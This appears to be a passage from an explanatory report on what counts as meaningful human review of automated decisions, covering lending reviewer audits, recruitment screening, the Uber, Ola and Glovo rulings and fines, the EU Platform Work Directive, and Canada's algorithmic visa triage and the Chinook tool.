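These are upper limits, because in every row the reviewers could have overridden 20 sound recommendations and corrected no errors. The lender therefore cannot interpret an override rate without estimating how often the system is wrong and checking whether the overrides were right.

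An error estimate also helps to assess the clerk who confirmed 500 recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the clerk receives a random selection, the chance that all 500 were sound is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in 100 billion, so the clerk almost certainly confirmed some errors, probably about 25. If only 0.2% are wrong, that chance is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the same record would be unremarkable. Even 25 missed errors would not prove that the clerk left the files unread, because the errors may not have been detectable from the files.

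To estimate the error rate, a lender can draw a random sample of recommendations and ask experienced staff to decide those cases from the full file without seeing the system's output. The staff need a clear definition of an error, such as a recommendation that does not follow from the true facts under the lender's own policy. This is a better test than whether the borrower later defaulted, since some sound loans fail.

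Suppose the staff find 20 errors in a sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 such samples.) The 10,000 recommendations therefore probably contain between 330 and 760 errors, so the 20 overrides corrected at most about 6% of them.

It is harder to show that reviewers have corrected nearly all the errors of a very accurate system. Even if the staff found no errors in the 400 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%. That would be 75 errors, and 20 overrides could have corrected little more than a quarter of them. The lender would need a much larger sample to rule this out.

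### Planting errors among the cases

A seeded-error test measures reviewers more directly. The lender plants known errors among the reviewers' ordinary cases and counts how many they catch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests recurring tests of this kind, which it calls "mystery shopping". These tests use misleading data or outputs that the reviewer should reject. The authority also suggests giving reviewers feedback on their accuracy.

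Suppose reviewers catch 21 of 60 planted errors, or 35%. Another 60 errors would probably give a somewhat different result, so the lender should also report an interval. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the share caught (*p*), the number of planted errors (*n*) and, for a 95% interval, *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For *p* = 0.35 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 24% to 48%. The lender can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but it cannot tell whether they catch a quarter or nearly half. If they caught 210 of 600, the share would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 31% to 39%.

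The test also makes the override rate more informative. If reviewers also catch 35% of real errors, and all 20 of their overrides were correct, the 10,000 recommendations probably contained about 57 errors (20 ÷ 0.35). The two ends of the interval give a range of about 42 to 83.

This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Suppose that, of the 60 planted errors, reviewers caught 16 of the 20 misplaced commas, 4 of the 20 debts that belonged to someone else and 1 of the 20 outdated debts. If most real errors involve someone else's debts, the lender should expect a catch rate closer to 20% than to the overall 35%. The 20% is also rough, because it is based on only 20 errors.

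A low catch rate does not by itself prove that reviews were token, because reviewers may read a file and still miss an error. To find out which is happening, a lender can plant both obvious and subtle errors. Anyone who opens the file should notice a payslip in another person's name, so reviewers who miss it are probably not opening files, and their decisions may be solely automated. Reviewers who catch obvious errors but miss subtle ones more likely need better training or information.

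The test should also include sound cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors. To avoid harming anyone, the lender should also use fictitious applicants or stop the altered cases before any result goes out.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can have a "chilling effect" and make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It adds that organisations can help prevent this by how they conduct and communicate the monitoring. The ministry's checks probably had a chilling effect on the Polish counsellors. Seeded errors could have the opposite effect if reviewers lose a bonus for each one they miss, because rejecting doubtful results would then be safer.

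A lender could tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, give each reviewer their own results privately and show managers only the team's results. Managers then could not identify a reviewer who never opens a file, so the lender might also show them individual results for reviewers who repeatedly miss obvious errors, provided it announces this rule beforehand.

### Regulators turn to recruitment

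Token review can lead to large fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts without real human intervention, according to Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026). In recruitment, the ICO has recently relied on voluntary discussions and letters. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which summarises its report of 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding is that many employers who use automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions.

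Most of the employers disagreed with that description, telling the ICO that their tools only supported decisions because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates manually. But the employers could not consistently show how they had prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Some managers may have read every application carefully, but their employers needed evidence of it.

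The ICO saw a tension between hiring efficiently and having a person meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate at every stage. In one of its examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending three minutes on each application would take 500 hours, so the company has a strong reason to let an automated tool reject most candidates.

The report is limited as evidence. The ICO says it came from voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, and employers who volunteer may differ from the rest. It also names no employers and does not cover what happened to candidates. Still, its findings are consistent with a survey the ICO cites, by the background-checking company Zinc. Of the 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals surveyed, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

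The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), which announced the report, says the regulator wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be automating decisions about candidates. All 16 have committed to acting on its recommendations. The ICO expects employers who automate hiring decisions to monitor for bias, tell candidates how the automation works and explain how to challenge a result.

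On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chose automated decision-making in recruitment for its sixth coordinated enforcement action, which will start during 2027. National authorities can decide in the coming weeks whether to join. The action will focus on candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. An employer may therefore have to show what its hiring managers did and what it told candidates who asked.

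An employer that cannot prove real involvement faces a more serious problem in the EU than in the UK. In the EU, the rejections would have been unlawful from the start unless an exception applied. UK law now mainly restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

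## Platform workers: why courts and regulators reached different findings

Ride-hailing and delivery companies use software to offer work, set pay and block accounts. A driver whose account is blocked earns nothing from the app until the company restores it, so it matters a great deal whether a person considered the case first. Between 2021 and 2026, two Amsterdam courts and the Dutch data protection authority examined how Uber deactivated drivers. The first court accepted that Uber's employees were meaningfully involved, the second found their involvement little more than symbolic, and the authority found that no person was involved at all. The findings concern partly different deactivations and different evidence, so they conflict less than they seem to.

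### The first rulings in Amsterdam

The cases began in late 2020, when workers' organisations, including the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), helped drivers from the UK and Portugal sue Uber and its smaller rival Ola. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because both companies control drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*.

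In one case, the Amsterdam District Court gave judgment against Uber in its absence on 24 February 2021, and the judgment became widely known in April. The court's declaration treats the decisions to accuse the drivers of fraud or other breaches and to deactivate them as solely automated (Zwenneblog, 2022). The court also ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber later claimed that it had not known about the proceedings (Hiessl, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, 2022).

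This default judgment provides very little evidence about what Uber's reviewers did. A Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded, so nobody tested any evidence about the reviewers' work.

Uber and Ola did defend three other cases, and the District Court decided all three on 11 March 2021. In one, four drivers contested their permanent deactivation for alleged fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's note, Uber said that software detected possible fraud and a specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. Based on this explanation, the court held that there had been meaningful human intervention and rejected the claim.

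The procedure Uber described would satisfy much of the European test if its staff followed it, since it included people with relevant experience, authority to decide and a duty to look into the facts. But Uber's description of how the team was supposed to work did not show what two particular employees had done about each of these four drivers.

The requirement that two people agree has the same weakness, because a company could describe its procedure in the same words whether or not both reviewers check the files independently. Suppose the software wrongly flags 50 drivers, and a reviewer who reads a file properly spots 60% of such mistakes. If two reviewers read the files independently, about eight of those drivers would still be deactivated (50 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer follows the first, 20 would be deactivated, and if neither opens a file, all 50 would be.

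In the case against Ola, the District Court found that one system, which imposed deductions and penalties on drivers, made solely automated decisions with significant effects. It ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful, according to EU Law Analysis' *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier ruling in which a court found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

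The drivers' organisations were less happy with the rulings as a whole. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that they objected to drivers having to prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency.

### What the Court of Appeal wanted to see

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases on 4 April 2023. In the deactivation case, it first addressed the burden of proof (paragraph reproduced in Dutch in Zwenne, 2024, *Actualiteiten AVG & UAVG*). The drivers had to assert, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were based solely on automated processing. However, Uber had to give fuller reasons than usual for its denial because it held most of the relevant information.

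The drivers therefore only had to give a plausible account of what had happened, for example that they received a message announcing the deactivation and had no contact with anyone at Uber. Uber then had to answer in detail, or the court could treat their account as established, even though the formal burden of proof stayed with the drivers.

This rule helped the drivers, but it is less favourable to claimants than the one the CJEU adopted for data security eight months later. The Amsterdam District Court had already taken a similar view in March 2023. In a case about Facebook, which Zwenne compares with the Uber ruling, it held that the controller must prove its processing is lawful. A court hearing the drivers' case today might therefore expect Uber to prove from the start that its reviewers were involved.

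According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the appeal, Uber said that its ERAF software applied dozens of rules to look for fraud and that two members of its operational risk team took the final step. The account adds that the team's protocols required employees to analyse facts and circumstances besides the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports Uber's claim that the team worked in Kraków and investigated every case manually.

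Unlike the District Court, the Court of Appeal expressly set out what makes human involvement meaningful. It used the Article 29 Working Party's criteria, as Hiessl explains. Uber did not show that its employees had met these criteria for drivers 1, 2 and 4. It did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber's messages to them also contained no specific details of the alleged fraud.

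The court also had no examples or figures of the risk team talking to a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. It concluded that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court Chambers, where a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer practises.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The District Court accepted it as a sufficient account of events, while the Court of Appeal wanted Uber to connect it to each driver. The Court of Appeal's approach is better because only Uber could have produced the case notes.

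Driver 3 lost. Uber stated that someone had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. Uber's message to driver 3 had also described the conduct that led to the decision.

An interview is useful evidence of meaningful involvement, but it should not be the test. An employee who merely reads out the accusation may have no intention of changing the result, while a reviewer who compares a driver's route with that day's road closures could be meaningfully involved without speaking to anyone. Still, drivers often know things that the software doesn't record, such as why they took a detour, so a reviewer who never asks will sometimes lack an important fact.

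The closing paragraph of WageIndicator's summary misreports the judgment. It states that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but the court accepted the claims of three of the four drivers.

The appeal ruling is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The court ruled only on how Uber had deactivated three drivers. It did not find that the Kraków team's work was always symbolic, and a ruling that a decision was solely automated does not establish that the driver was innocent.

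### What followed from a fraud finding

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give the three successful drivers information about the decisions. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), notes that the court thought a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate, since Uber could give a partial explanation. The explanation had to cover the factors Uber took into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level.

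In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the required explanation. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* also records the finding of non-compliance.

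In London, platform operators, mostly Uber, told Transport for London, the licensing authority, which drivers they had accused of fraud. The authority withdrew some of these drivers' licences without investigating further, which also stopped them from working for other platforms. According to Hiessl, several decisions in 2021 ordered the authority to reinstate licences. Involving a second organisation did not protect the drivers, because the authority acted on the accusations without examining the facts.

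### Which decisions are serious enough

In the other two appeals, drivers wanted information about systems that offered them rides, set prices and rated them. Here the courts disagreed mainly about the law, since nobody had settled when everyday platform decisions have the significant effects that Article 22 requires.

The District Court set a high threshold, holding that ride allocation, pricing, bonuses and even a temporary block on suspicion of fraud did not affect drivers significantly enough. The Court of Appeal reversed all these findings because such decisions determine whether a person can make a living as a driver. Both courts relied on the same guidelines, under which one factor is whether an effect is prolonged or permanent. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, lists the processes that the Court of Appeal treated as automated decisions, including ride assignment, price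 calculation, driver ratings and fraud scores.

The guidelines can support either view of a single ride. A driver who misses one €12 fare has suffered no lasting harm, but if the system offers the same driver 10% fewer rides all year, the total loss may be large even though each missed fare is small. The Court of Appeal's approach fits that situation better, though it leaves open how large the cumulative effect has to be.

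Uber argued that passengers gave the driver ratings and that it only calculated an average. The court answered that Uber's own privacy statement made a low average a possible ground for deactivation, so the average could indirectly have considerable effects on drivers. It held that Ola's fraud probability score affected drivers significantly because Ola used it to decide whether to take further measures. A bad score was also a serious accusation that could lead to a report to the licensing authority. Zwenne points out that the court treated the score itself as the decision, as the CJEU did with credit scores in SCHUFA later that year.

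Both courts found that Ola's "Guardian" system fell outside Article 22. The system alerts staff to irregularities that may indicate a safety problem, and a person then calls to check. Hiessl thinks this is comparable to a decision with meaningful human involvement.

In a German case about Amazon's warehouses, the Hanover Administrative Court held in February 2023 that a system which drafted feedback for supervisors to give to employees was outside Article 22, because supervisors were free to use the draft or not. Amazon also had software that moved employees between tasks automatically, but the court did not mention Article 22 in relation to it, perhaps because it considered the effect too minor. That view need not conflict with the Dutch appeal rulings, because the facts differ. An employee who is moved to another task is still at work, while a driver who receives no ride offers is not earning.

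### The Dutch authority's fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 and published the decision four days later, which is why some reports, such as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), give the date as 21 August. The infringements took place in Europe between 2018 and 2022.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), adds that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU.

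The new fine covers two kinds of deactivation. Uber temporarily blocked drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to take unnecessary detours or accept trips they did not intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. According to CNIL, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The authority also objected that Uber had not adequately informed drivers.

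Uber rejects the decision and says it will appeal, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings.

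Uber's first point does not rebut the finding about temporary blocks, because an employee who later restores an account took no part in blocking it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has rejected the view that temporary blocks for suspected fraud are generally too minor for Article 22 to apply, though a court could still consider a very short block too minor.

The dispute about low ratings is factual, and Uber should be able to show who decided each permanent deactivation, when, and what that person looked at. If it has such records, this part of the fine will be hard to defend, but if it has only a policy requiring human review, it will face the same problem it did in the Court of Appeal.

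Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by it, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. The number of people affected is still relevant to how serious an infringement is, so a court may well want the total for all five years.

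### Glovo's riders in Italy

The Italian data protection authority had already examined a different argument about human involvement in June 2021, when it fined Foodinho, the company that runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy. Glovo used an algorithm called Jarvis to assign orders to riders, and a scoring system, the "system of excellence", to decide who could book which shifts.

Glovo argued that these decisions were not solely automated because people had set the parameters and could correct the results. According to Hiessl, the authority rejected this argument. Staff corrected the results for only a small minority of riders, and the UK regulator likewise does not count designing a system as human involvement.

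Glovo had also told riders that it did not take automated decisions, that it generated all the parameters manually and that it did not create profiles. The authority found these statements inaccurate. It did not decide whether Glovo could rely on the contract exception, because Glovo lacked the safeguards the exception requires. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, for €5 million, in a case that included the automatic deactivation of riders' accounts.

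### How much of the conflict is real

| Decision | Who examined it | Facts and evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber deactivations for alleged fraud or other breaches | District Court, February 2021 | Uber did not appear | Solely automated |
| Permanent Uber deactivations for fraud, four drivers | District Court, March 2021 | Uber described a specialised team in which two people had to agree | Meaningful human involvement |
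| The same, drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 | A similar description, but no sign of contact with the drivers or of how staff influenced the result | Solely automated |
| The same, driver 3 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 | An undisputed interview before the deactivation | Human involvement plausible, so the driver lost |
| Temporary Uber blocks for suspected fraud | Both courts | Software imposed the block | District Court: effect not significant. Court of Appeal: significant |
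| Ride allocation and pricing at Uber and Ola | Both courts | Software matched drivers with passengers and set prices | District Court: effect not significant. Court of Appeal: significant |
| Ola's deductions and penalties | Both courts | Software imposed them, and Ola claimed no exception | Covered by Article 22 |
| Temporary Uber blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent ones for low ratings | Dutch authority, August 2026 | No human took part, though Uber disputes this for permanent deactivations | Solely automated |
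| Glovo's order assignment and shift booking | Italian authority, June 2021 | People set parameters and corrected a few results | Solely automated |

Most of these findings differ because the cases involved different facts or procedures. The default judgment involved no defence, and driver 3's case differed from the other three because of the interview. The Dutch authority's decision is also compatible with the District Court's acceptance of the risk team's role, because they concerned different measures. The court considered permanent deactivations for fraud, in which Uber said the team took part, whereas the authority penalised temporary blocks for fraud and deactivations for low ratings.

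The two remaining conflicts between the courts were over how much detail a company must give when it says that people reviewed a decision, and how serious a decision must be before Article 22 applies. On both points, the Court of Appeal's view replaced the District Court's in these cases. Like the Court of Appeal, the Dutch authority found that a temporary block can significantly affect a driver. No court or authority suggested that a token review counts as meaningful human involvement.

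In practice, the records a platform keeps make the difference. If Uber had shown, for example, that its team reviewed 1,000 fraud flags in a year, contacted 700 drivers and cleared 180 of them, and had produced the notes on the four claimants, the Court of Appeal might well have reached the same result as the District Court.

### Pay and ride allocation

The Court of Appeal had to decide only whether drivers could have information about ride allocation and pricing, not whether Uber may lawfully automate those processes. The Dutch foundation WIE International now raises the question of lawfulness in a collective action. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the foundation's summons, sets out its claims.

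The foundation wants to represent everyone who has completed at least one trip through Uber's driver app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. It argues that Uber's software decides which driver gets a trip and how much the trip pays, without human involvement and without a valid exception under Article 22. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its algorithms, and to data transfers to the US between August 2021 and November 2023. It wants Uber to stop the automated decisions and the training, destroy the data it used for both and compensate drivers.

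The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses from economists at the consultancy Oxera. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers earned less per hour on balance, with an average fall in income of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, the share was 66.7% and the average fall was £5,337. The figures should be treated with caution because one side commissioned them and the data came from drivers' access requests, which drivers who had lost income may have been more likely to make. Slightly more than half of the drivers in the Dutch data did not lose income, so the court would have to separate the effect of the software from other causes, such as changes in demand.

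Uber could hardly meet this claim by adding human reviewers. If a platform handled 100,000 trips a day and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the reviews would take about 833 hours a day, and passengers would have to wait while each trip was reviewed. The case is therefore likely to depend on whether the decisions are significant and whether an exception applies.

Uber's most obvious argument is that the contract exception applies because nobody can match drivers and passengers in seconds by hand. That is convincing for choosing a nearby car, but less so for setting each driver's pay individually, since a platform could use a published rate per kilometre and minute. Even if the exception applied, Uber would owe drivers the safeguards in Article 22(3). No court in the cases that Hiessl reviewed had settled how these safeguards would work in such a highly automated business. The proposed Digital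 Omnibus would make the contract exception easier to use, which could help Uber with future decisions if it becomes law.

The Dutch fine may lead to a second collective action. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a compensation claim.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates several of these situations more directly than the GDPR does. Its rules on algorithms protect both self-employed people and employees. They cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by adding a competent reviewer.

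Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. It contains no exception for contracts or consent. A platform could therefore no longer let software block a driver on suspicion of fraud and have an employee look at the case three days later. But a stranger using a licensed driver's account can then keep carrying passengers until someone reviews the alert, so a platform that wants to act quickly will need trained staff at all hours.

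The article doesn't say that the human's part must be "meaningful". Courts still have good reason to reject any argument a platform might make that an employee who clicks "confirm" has taken the decision, because that reading would defeat the purpose of the rule and conflict with how courts have treated token reviews under the GDPR.

The rest of Article 10 covers oversight of the system as a whole. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions, and must evaluate those effects at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. The people responsible must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Counsellors in the Polish employment offices had no comparable protection.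 It is less clear whether the directive's protection extends to a member of a risk team who decides individual cases but has no part in the wider oversight.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported, and a contact person to discuss the facts with. If a platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers may ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

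Under the Court of Appeal's reading of the GDPR, a driver can obtain an explanation only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš criticised that limit because an algorithm may play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Article 11 removes the limit for many platform workers. Driver 3, whose information request failed after the interview, would have had a much stronger claim under such a rule.

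However, Article 11 does not apply to "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. These can include self-employed people who offer services to consumers through a platform. Some drivers may therefore have to rely on the 2019 regulation's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, though Article 10 still protects them.

Under the directive, ordinary pay and ride allocation will usually be subject to the oversight and explanation rules rather than the requirement that a human make the decision. WIE International's main question therefore still has to be answered under the GDPR.

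Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The deadline matters to drivers because they cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late, its drivers will usually have to rely on existing national law and the GDPR until the legislature acts. The UK is outside the EU and has no duty to adopt the directive, so London's drivers, who brought most of the Amsterdam claims, will not benefit from it for their work in the UK.

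## Visa and immigration decisions sorted by algorithm

Many immigration authorities work much as the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to, with a person making the decisions that do the most harm. Software sorts or summarises the applications, and an officer signs any refusal. The signature does not show how much the officer decided, because the software may already have determined which applicants get a closer look and which parts of a file the officer sees first.

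### How Canada sorts visitor visa applications

Canada has used algorithms to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began with online applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister.

Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* draws on internal documents to explain how IRCC built its system for applications from China. Officers in Beijing wrote one set of rules, using statistics and past trends. Software produced a second set by testing millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and keeping those that were reliably associated with the same outcome in past cases. The second set forms a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that puts each application in one group.

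An application then goes through these steps:

1. The system applies the officers' rules, followed by the model's rules.
2. It places the application in a tier. The documents Meurrens Law describes refer to low, medium and high risk.
3. If the application is routine, the system records that the applicant meets the conditions for a visa. Some people who received approval to visit Canada in the past ten years qualify for this.
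4. An officer checks these applicants for admissibility, which includes security and criminality, and makes the final decision.
5. Officers assess everyone else in full.

To check the system, the department also sends a share of the automatic findings for full human review, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

In routine cases, the officer no longer has to decide whether the applicant is eligible, but may reconsider eligibility if they find contrary information. In all other cases, the officer formally decides everything. The system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

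*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's published impact assessment of this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment describes the tiers as levels of complexity. It also states that officers do not learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis of a file.

Withholding the system's analysis from officers is almost the reverse of what the Dutch and British regulators recommend, since they want reviewers to understand the system. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a label from influencing the officer, but an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can still tell that the system did not approve it automatically. IRCC trains officers not to treat this as a reason for refusal, which suggests that it takes the risk of such influence seriously.

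Limiting automation to favourable findings does not remove bias. If officers used to refuse too many people from one region, a model that learns from their decisions will find fewer reliable patterns of approval there. Applicants from that region will then get the fast route less often, even though no software refuses them. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada says it reviews the rules for discriminatory effects before using them.

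In Canada, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two systems that can give final approval to an application without an officer, one for electronic travel authorisations and one for a temporary Ukrainian programme. These are solely automated decisions, but applicants have little reason to complain about them because they are approvals.

### What the federal directive requires

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, sets requirements according to a system's expected impact. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, and the score determines the impact level.

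| Level | Expected impact | Human part in the decision | Expert review of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None required |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | The same as level 1 | At least one expert or expert body |
| 3 | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision | At least one expert or expert body |
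| 4 | Very high, permanent and irreversible | The same as level 3 | At least two |

The visitor visa system is at level 2, as IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) confirms. According to Das and colleagues, this level also requires measures such as bias testing, quarterly reviews, a human override and a means of recourse.

At level 2, however, the directive does not require an officer to make the final decision, and Canada's immigration act expressly allows automated systems to make decisions. The promise that only officers refuse visas therefore rests mainly on IRCC's own policy. Automating refusals would probably raise the questionnaire score to a level at which a person must make the final decision, but IRCC fills in the questionnaire itself.

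The word "reversible" is also doubtful here. Das and colleagues quote a pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but their visitor visas had already been refused. A later approval would reverse the refusal, but it could come too late for the birth.

### Chinook, step by step

IRCC developed Chinook, a separate tool, in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of temporary visa applications. It runs on Microsoft Excel and takes information from IRCC's case management system. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithm and does not recommend outcomes.

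An officer receives a batch of applications on one spreadsheet, with columns such as age and marital status. The officer can open the applicants' documents while using the spreadsheet and keep temporary working notes. The spreadsheet may also show "risk indicators", which alert officers to trends or concerns, and keywords, which can mark a case as urgent, for example because of a wedding. Another module then offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. The officer records the decision in the main system.

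According to Meurrens Law, officers who open Chinook see a message that it does not replace reviewing documents. They should write their own note if the generated reasons do not match theirs. That is sound advice, but following it takes more work than accepting the standard text.

IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18% to 30% in a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020. It attributes the gain to less waiting for slow systems and says that officers review files as thoroughly as before. Critics suspect that officers open fewer documents. Both explanations could be true. The efficiency figure does not measure how many documents officers open, but a log of the documents they opened before and after the change could be used to test the critics' suspicion.

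Risk indicators are the part of Chinook most likely to influence a decision. Officers enter them, but since 2023 a machine learning tool has also searched past cases for patterns of fraud. Its findings go to risk assessment staff first, and IRCC says it does not share them directly with the officers who decide individual applications.

### What the Canadian courts have accepted

Canada has no federal equivalent of Article 22 for these decisions. A refused applicant can seek judicial review in the Federal Court, which examines whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 *Vavilov* judgment, a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. The court therefore looks mainly at the officer's reasons, and only indirectly at how the officer produced them.

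In *Ocran*, the Federal Court (2022) dismissed a challenge by a 28-year-old woman from Ghana who wanted to study business in Calgary. The officer noted that her uncle in Canada would pay for everything, that she had no dependants and that her study plan did not fit her career. The court agreed with her that the officer had not really explained the last point, but did not think this serious enough to overturn the refusal.

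According to *Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022), IRCC used the litigation as a test case to obtain the court's approval of Chinook, but that approval "never came". CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, explains that IRCC had filed evidence about why Chinook's spreadsheets were missing from the court record. The court decided the case on other grounds and left that issue open.

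A year later, in *Haghshenas*, an Iranian entrepreneur argued that AI in the form of Chinook had decided his work permit application. The Federal Court (2023) found on the evidence that a visa officer had decided it. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but considered this irrelevant, because the question was whether the decision was reasonable, and to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance". IRCC, however, denies that Chinook is AI.

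The officer's notes in that case specifically criticised the proposed salary for an elevator engineer, the lack of warehouse space in the business plan and the profit forecasts, which had no evidence of clients behind them. Somebody had evidently read the plan, so the result would probably have been the same under a European test of involvement. But the court's reasoning was broader than these facts required, because it would make the origin of the reasons irrelevant even where the notes were less convincing.

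Other rulings from 2023 show where applicants can succeed. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe *Raja*, in which the applicant lost for lack of evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. In *Safarian*, the notes were mostly standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook, and the court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not responded to a detailed study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application.

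*Mehrara* contains the fullest examination of Chinook. An Iranian woman who had run a production workshop wanted to study management in Canada, and an officer using Chinook refused her application and her son's. Their lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly exhibits, on Chinook and related technology. They argued that the software had restricted the officer's judgment, and asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use Chinook have considered all the evidence.

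The Federal Court (2024) called the first argument speculative because the applicants' estimate of how much time the officer had for their file rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. It rejected the second because the reasons and the evidence were enough to judge the refusal without Chinook's spreadsheet or the officer's working notes. The applicants still won because the officer had doubted that the study plan was logical without explaining why the woman's detailed account of it was wrong. The court ordered a different officer to decide the application again.

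During cross-examination, the officer said she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. The court reasonably took this, together with a file entry showing that there were none, as evidence that risk indicators had played no part in the refusal. A Dutch or British regulator would probably also ask why an officer was using a tool without understanding one of its main features.

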